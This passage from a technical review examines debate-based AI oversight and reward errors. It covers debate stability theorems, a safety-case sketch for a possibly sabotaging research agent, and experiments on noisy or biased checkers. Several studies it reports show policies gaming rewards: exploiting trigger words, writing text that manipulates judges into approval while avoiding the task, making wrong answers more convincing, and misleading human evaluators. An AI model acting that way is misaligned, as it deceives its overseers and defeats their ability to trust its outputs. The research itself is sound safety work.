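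An honest Alice can lose if she knows only unstable arguments for a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because an honest Bob can still win on average against false claims. Their July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

Stability doesn't make the human's answers correct. The available reward rises by a factor of $\rho$ in each round so that exposing a lie late in the debate outweighs earlier losses. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels of supporting claims, Alice's opening answer earns at most 1/256, while the final comparison with the human is worth up to 1. A human error that Alice expects and Bob doesn't can earn her 256 times as much as a good opening answer. Once Bob learns to predict such errors, the extra reward disappears, but his estimates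 then match the human's mistakes. The theorem guarantees correct answers to nearly all questions after successful training, but the human still defines what is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with one that holds for every question. In the paper's protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is less stable than the rules allow or picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. If her answer is false, each round has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of moving to another false claim. A debate with $d$ rounds therefore catches her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, which is 1/64 for $\rho = 4$ and three rounds. At that rate, catching her with 99% probability could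 take 293 debates.

Repeating the debate this many times requires a very reliable human. If the human errs at random on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice loses at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. The rules would have to compare loss rates instead, which would be 1% for an honest Alice and at least 2.5% for a dishonest one. Running more debates would distinguish the two. But if the human shares every mistake that a dishonest Alice's argument depends on, the dishonest Alice loses no more debates than an honest one would, and repetition can't expose her.

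Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions. They describe a different approach by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), which covers computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are corrupted. Such a computation would tolerate human errors up to that fraction, wherever they occurred among the answers it used.

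### What a safety case needs from the judge

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent is trained through debate, and a model that simulates human judgment decides the outcomes. The argument depends on three conditions: training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which the agent rarely errs, training continues during use to keep errors rare, and so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in the setting where the agent is used.

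Buhl and colleagues expect random judge errors to average out during training, so they ask only for limits on systematic error, both in the human's judgments compared with reality and in the simulated judge's compared with the human's. The simulated judge can err much as a reward model does, but it might also misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence about the human's errors, though that evidence may not apply to questions whose answers are unknown. Elasky and colleagues describe their measurements as a test of a narrower prerequisite, namely whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal at all.

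The sketch by Buhl and colleagues doesn't specify how low the judge's systematic error must be, but it does define a tolerance for the agent's errors. Since nobody can tell where the reward fails, they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and that sabotage requires at least $Z$ bad actions. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee that every run stays below $Z$. Suppose $Z$ is 50 and an agent takes 10,000 actions per run, erring on 0.1% of them on average. That is an average of 10 errors per run, but an agent that concentrated its errors could make 50 in one run out of five and none in the others.

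The proposed setting limits the damage from each run. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, returns a research paper, and is reset before the next run. Its questions exclude value judgments, partly because the researchers expect less systematic bias on other questions. Developers use a paper only if it passes several debates, though this does little against an error that the judge repeats across debates.

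Buhl and colleagues restrict the argument to low-stakes settings because retraining corrects the agent only after it has acted, which is too late if a single action could be catastrophic. Their bound on total harm has two parts. One comes from the delay before retraining and grows with the square root of the number of decisions. The other comes from the error rate that remains after training and grows in proportion to the number of decisions. A systematic error that training never removes therefore keeps adding harm at the same rate, which is tolerable only if each decision can do little harm.

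## Experiments that inject errors on purpose

To see how reward errors affect training, researchers corrupt a correct reward in a known way and compare the results with those of training on the uncorrupted reward. They mostly use arithmetic, mathematics and programming tasks, where software can check the answers. None of these experiments includes a debate, so the injected errors are only a substitute for a debate judge's errors.

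### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets. They flipped the labels in a random share of the pairs, so that the rejected response was marked as preferred. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of the accuracy they had with the original labels. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the model kept more than 90%.

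These percentages understate the damage because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's clean accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means an accuracy of 66.5%, and keeping 78.9% means about 55%, only five points better than guessing.

As the share of flipped labels rose, the models' confidence fell before their accuracy did. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, but the better response usually still scored higher. The flip formula predicts this shrinkage, and accuracy drops only when the differences in score become small enough for chance variation to reverse them. The probabilities also became more reliable. On one dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the models trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

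A drop in confidence could therefore alert a developer to random errors that an accuracy test misses. It would not reveal a consistent bias, because a reward model can learn one as confidently as any other preference. Shen and colleagues also found that confidence fell sooner on HH-RLHF than on some other datasets, and they suspect that its original labels were noisier. A dataset that already contains errors can tolerate fewer new ones. For example, if 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random leaves 38% wrong.

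Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested higher noise rates. They used labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced a share of the labels with ones drawn at random. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the noisy labels and measured its accuracy on two standard tests for reward models.

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
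|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Replacing a label with a random level does less damage than flipping it, because the random level reverses the preference only three times in seven. Replacing 75% of the labels therefore reverses about 32% of them. The model trained on these labels kept 86% of the RewardBench accuracy it had with clean labels, which is within the range that Shen and colleagues found when 30% of labels were flipped.

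Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves labels by one level. Accuracy hardly changed, even when they shifted every label. But they chose the direction of each shift at random, so the shifts averaged out, whereas a judge's consistent bias would not. Errors that depend on the content of the outputs can be harder to handle. Gupta and Joshi cite *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), in which such errors severely weakened a leading noise-resistant method in some settings. In those settings, a method with no explicit noise correction often did better.

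### Policies trained on random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that the sign of J decides the direction of learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight outputs per problem and no KL penalty. They checked each program with unit tests, then corrupted the reward at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt. The results below are averages over five runs.

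| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. The collapse was faster than expected from the equation, since a J of −0.1 is a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer outputs, which scored zero when they exceeded the length limit. That would have added false negatives and pushed J down further. The noisy runs with positive J all finished below the clean run, but training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unclear whether they would have caught up.

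False positives reduced the gain from training more than false negatives did at the same J. The policy trained with 70% false negatives gained 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for 70% false positives. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formulas for late training, but under those formulas a judge that never rejects a correct answer should do better, and that judge produced the smaller gain. A better explanation is that the policy was still wrong on most attempts, and under the equation a strict judge does better in that situation.

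The advantage can reverse on an easier task. Egashira and colleagues, whose main results come later in this section, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 93.5% accuracy with clean rewards. It reached 87.4% with 50% random false positives but only 80.0% with 50% random false negatives. The equation predicts this reversal once most answers are correct. (Their smaller model showed a slight difference in the other direction.)

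Gupta and Joshi describe two further studies in which training tolerated many random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Their Qwen2.5-7B policy's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the errors. The policy learned nothing when they reversed the rewards for half the questions.

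The result at 40% is surprising because each reversed question had a J of −1 and, on its own, should have taught the policy to answer incorrectly. The policy presumably learned general skills from the other 60% and applied them to all the questions. The researchers chose the reversed questions at random, so no feature of a question indicated whether right or wrong answers would earn the reward. If a debate judge is usually wrong about one subject, the subject itself is such a feature, and the policy could learn to answer badly in that subject alone.

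Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, compared two ways of flipping rewards on programming problems. When they reversed the rewards for whole groups of outputs, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run at rates of up to 15%, but flipping the rewards of 10% of individual outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that reversing a group in which every output is correct still leaves all the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from it. If only one reward were flipped in such a group of eight, group normalization would give that correct output an advantage of −2.65.

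A real model's errors did more damage than these flips. When a 4-billion-parameter model supplied the reward, the best result was 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter model.

### Why some studies found large losses

Other experiments with random errors found much larger losses. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) measured losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, depending heavily on the model. Three features of the set-up probably contributed to the larger losses. The researchers trained for a fixed number of passes, so slower learning directly lowered accuracy. They also used a KL penalty, which has a stronger effect when J is low. And they left out ratio clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the probability of an output. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score after training with errors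 by about 6 points.

How much error a policy tolerates also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B policy collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, while Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40%. Noise can also damage abilities that the training doesn't target. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected errors lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on ARC-C, a science question test, from 73.9 to 43.9.

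Some of the apparent tolerance may be specific to Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but one possible cause is that Qwen had memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a policy can improve without any information in the reward, its improvement under noisy rewards is weak evidence that training tolerates noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

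### Systematic errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of random and systematic errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to solve sums with three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four outputs per question. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct checker.

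The researchers then added one kind of error to the checker. For random errors, it flipped 20% or 50% of the rewards for either correct or incorrect answers. For systematic false negatives, it rejected correct answers depending on whether they contained a common LaTeX formatting mark. For systematic false positives, it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, or any output that contained a particular word. Afterwards, they tested each policy on 500 new questions.

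| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
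| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal when the checker makes almost no errors. It is delayed when the policy lags behind the clean run but ends close to it, as they found with random errors and systematic false negatives. In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off well below the clean result, as it did for near misses and "Certainly". In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, as it did for "python". OLMo trained with 50% random false negatives finished 13.5 points below the clean run, so "delayed" understates the effect of those errors.

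When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every output then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from.

Policies often found ways around systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and nearly all answers were in English at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify the text. Accuracy rose in both cases after a delay.

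The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the starting policy also mattered. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. The same model collapsed when the checker accepted near misses, unless they were extremely close to the right answer. The two base models had only plateaued under that error. A developer therefore can't tell how dangerous a checker's error is without considering which policy will train on it.

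### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. The policy put "Certainly" at the start and then usually did the sum correctly. When it used "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. For the sum above, it reported −33.054 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association as the trigger's conditional advantage:

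$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the group-normalized advantage that output $y$ would receive from a perfect checker. If one in four outputs to every question is correct, each correct output has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. The conditional advantage is then +0.58 if half of the outputs with the trigger are correct, and −0.58 if none are.

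The researchers tested this with three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the starting outputs. They trained one policy for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about as many with a negative one. These four runs illustrate the main patterns.

| Trigger phrase | Share of starting outputs | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
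| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, even when they were less common at first, because the policy learned them along with correct answers. A common phrase with a negative advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the policy repeated the prompt instead of answering. Less common phrases with a negative advantage tended to die out.

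Gupta and Joshi summarise these results as a loss of accuracy that follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't rank the four examples correctly. In order from lowest product to highest, final accuracy is 2% for "reason step by", 89% for "let me verify", 72% for "add the first" and 68% for "to the result". Accuracy is best in the middle of the range, where a phrase's conditional advantage is slightly negative and the phrase is rare enough to die out.

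Even the rarer phrases in this test appeared in about one output in twenty, so the experiment provides little evidence about a flaw that appears once in a thousand outputs, which a long training run might still find. Calculating conditional advantage also requires a trusted checker, which a developer usually lacks for the questions debate is meant to settle.

The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues repeated the near-miss experiment with a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so it started with fewer false positives and a higher J. But the policies ended up worse, particularly OLMo, probably because the reward now trained them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

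### Mixing in a trusted check

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker once every ten steps was enough to leave training little more than delayed. For the "python" error, infrequent use of the perfect checker only slowed the collapse, but using it every second step prevented the collapse.

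The trigger usually survived even when the trusted checks worked. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker accepted everything and no longer provided useful information. The remaining improvement came from the steps that used the perfect checker. To use this approach in debate, a developer would need trustworthy verdicts for up to half of training, which would remove much of the reason for using a weak judge.

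### Errors tied to particular questions

Some systematic errors depend on the question in a way that the policy can't turn into a general strategy. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers, so the checker rewarded those particular mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the average loss across five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with every reference replaced.

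The loss at 100% would probably have been larger if all the replacements had been wrong, but 16.4% were correct. The policy's answers also became less varied. Given several attempts at a problem, it was less likely to find a correct answer than before training. Forward correction, Cai and colleagues' method for known error rates, didn't help even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates.

This resembles a debate judge who shares the policy's false beliefs. The policy can't learn a single phrase or style that wins such a judge's approval on every question. But the judge rewards the mistakes the policy already tends to make, so they remain in its answers.

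*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines errors that nobody injected. The original tests for a set of Python problems accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a more extensive set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs proved wrong on inspection. Training on the original tests raised the measured reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The amount of reward from false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps. Each flaw in the tests was specific to one problem, so exploiting it didn't teach the policy anything useful for the others.

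Natural false negatives can still impair training. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that when a rule-based mathematics checker rejected correct answers, early learning slowed and the final score fell to 51.82, compared with 54.46 after they repaired the errors.

### Biases planted in a model judge

Word triggers in a program are a crude substitute for the biases of a language model that evaluates answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer by planting eight biases in model judges that scored answers against a list of criteria. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies learned to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

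A developer who stopped after 100 steps would therefore have missed some of the exploits. The two biases that the policy did not exploit might still be exploited in a longer run or by another policy. Gupta and Joshi count this study among those that depend on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. The study's result on detection is hopeful, because an auditing agent with no knowledge of the judge identified all six runs in which the policy had exploited a bias.

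Real judges also have several biases at once, and their combined effect can be hard to predict. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule that rejects English answers with the one that accepts outputs containing "Certainly", and gave the rejection rule priority. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped using "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although the "Certainly" rule alone had caused only a plateau.

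### Triggers that work only some of the time

A critic may expose a flaw in some debates and miss it in others. Egashira and colleagues tested a rough equivalent by making their triggers work only part of the time. When "python" earned a reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The Qwen policy first got worse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked in only 50% of cases, the policy stopped exploiting it, and training was close to the clean run.

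The reason is probably the same as in the earlier 1% example. Exposing the trigger in half of the debates was enough there because correct answers earned the reward more often.

The comparison with debate is still imprecise, because the trigger failed at random, whereas a critic may reliably catch a flaw in easy arguments and miss it in hard ones. The policy could then shift towards the hard arguments, where the critic always misses the flaw.

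## Experiments that optimize against reward models and fixed judges

In the experiments below, the policy can exploit errors that the reward model or judge already has, rather than errors that researchers injected and therefore know about. None of the experiments includes a debate. To check whether a higher reward means better outputs, the researchers also evaluate the outputs with something not used in training, such as a stronger model, an answer key or a group of people.

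### Gold and proxy reward models

The usual design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judgment with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. For 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions, they always labeled the response with the higher gold model score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model only to score the results.

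The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In one example, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 sampled answers, the proxy picked a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores are approximately

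$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They expect the reinforcement learning formula to fail very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

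With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the slope of the best-of-n curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d = 2$. The divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each value of $d$ corresponds to a number of samples.

| Samples per question | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
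| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The first six samples provide three quarters of the possible gain, and drawing 22,000 would do no better than drawing six.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and a gold score of 1.36. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to a divergence of 20 and a score of 1.79. Increasing the proxy's size had this kind of effect in the experiments, because $\beta$ fell steadily while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

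More data also helped. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

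Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

### What an unbiased gold model leaves out

The gold model defined the truth in these experiments, so its labels contained no errors. The gold score fell only because the proxies had generalised badly from limited data.

Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Simple noise in the proxy would not have caused the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both the gold score and the noise normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the proxy score would be a gain in the gold score, so the gold score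 would keep rising.

A debate judge makes its own errors before any reward model is involved. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the gap between labels and what people really want. Larger proxy models and datasets brought the reward closer to the truth in their experiments only because the labels were true. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

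Later work has done more to extend the curves than to fill this gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets, whereas earlier research often took the proxy as given. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these policies, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

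### Policies that also fool the gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with current language models. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small policies for up to 1,200 steps.

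Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up with a high score from that judge and a declining score from the gold judge. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising.

The judges' accuracy before training would not have predicted this. The table shows their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

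| Judge | Agreement | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught from the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, taught from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, taught from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

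The rise in gold scores only partly reflected better responses. The scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. In all 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected from a Llama-3.1-8B policy, the policy avoided the task and wrote text that led the judge to approve of the response. The judge's instructions already warned against manipulative outputs, and several attempts to strengthen the warning failed.

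The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored this small policy at 89.6%, above several far more capable models. The policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical questions, but another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on them. Policies that started from Qwen models didn't match the Llama policy's results on this benchmark.

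One likely explanation is that the small judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy that exploited the small judge would then exploit the gold judge too. A developer who used the stronger gold judge to check for reward hacking would have seen only improvement.

Some policies exploit judges in ways that anyone would notice after reading a few samples, though the same reader might miss a policy that had learned to write plausible wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of outputs collapsed into the same stock opening phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs.

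### Self-play that makes errors more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied such a policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou measured true accuracy on 1,319 test questions, using an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

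After two rounds of this self-play, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy remained at about 0.20. The original judge also accepted the new wrong answers more often than the old ones, so the policy's answers had changed, not just the judge's standards. Other models that had no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Youden's J, before and after |
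|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65%, 91% | 0.31, 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48%, 57% | 0.27, 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76%, 92% | 0.21, 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57%, 77% | 0.38, 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all in agreement | 44%, 55% | 0.31, 0.09 |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect on the panel. The unanimous panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after self-play across three runs.

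If the three judges in the panel had erred independently at their final rates, they would have agreed on about 47% of the wrong answers. Their tendency to make the same mistakes added only eight percentage points in this run. The panel failed mainly because self-play had made the answers more convincing to each judge individually.

Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. It also raised the acceptance rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

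Zhou chose conditions that favoured this outcome. The policy had to answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, so about 80% of its answers were wrong from the start. When it could reason step by step, the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank from 0.74 to between 0.09 and 0.13. In a replication with Gemma as policy and judge, three of five runs showed the effect.

The flat accuracy is also weaker evidence against training on the judge than it seems, because rewarding correct answers directly raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Two short rounds of training left little room for improvement under any reward. However, rewarding correct answers didn't inflate the judge's pass rate, so the inflation came from optimizing against the judge.

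Selection alone can produce the same gap. When judges chose the best of 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, the gap between approval and correctness grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that worked hardly changed.

### Human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people are vulnerable to the same process in reading comprehension and programming. The study used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models with 7 billion parameters, with cheaper substitutes for human judgment as the reward. One reward model learned from verdicts on arguments from Khan and colleagues' debate research, and another from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people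 mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Afterwards, people judged the outputs without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The figures compare the models before and after training.

| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
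| Reading, general preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Wen and colleagues measured the acceptance of wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain why people accepted more wrong answers. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

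The trained reading model selected or invented evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. A model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

The policies never received the human evaluators' verdicts during training, but the methods they learned for exploiting flaws in a reward model, or in two simple tests, also misled those evaluators. A debate judge's weaknesses could reach a policy through a reward model in the same way, although the short time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead.

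Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model with a deliberately planted flaw. It did little better than chance on programs from their trained programming model. Success at detecting planted behaviour may therefore be poor evidence that a detector will catch behaviour learned during training.

### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can fit several reward models and trust a score only when they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two ways of doing this in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. One optimized the lowest score in the group, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-n, these methods almost eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimization. The results held when 25% of the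 labels were noisy.

Ensembles reduce errors that differ between reward models. If three reward models score an output at 2.0, 2.1 and −0.5, taking the lowest score avoids a mistake that two of them share by chance. But if the labels favor longer outputs and all three models have learned to add 0.4 for length, the lowest score still includes the 0.4. The gold labels in this experiment had no such bias, so it tested ensembles only against variance between reward models.

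Zhou's panel is a harder test because its judges came from different model families, yet self-play still found answers that convinced all of them. Zhou also cites *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, propose a single reward model to avoid the cost of training and running several large ones. It bases each score on a few factors and pushes the influence of the rest towards zero. This is meant to suppress incidental features such as length and style, and they report much less overoptimization. The model may discard a feature that happened to accompany good answers in the data, but nothing in its design would make it ignore one that the judge consistently rewards.

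### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

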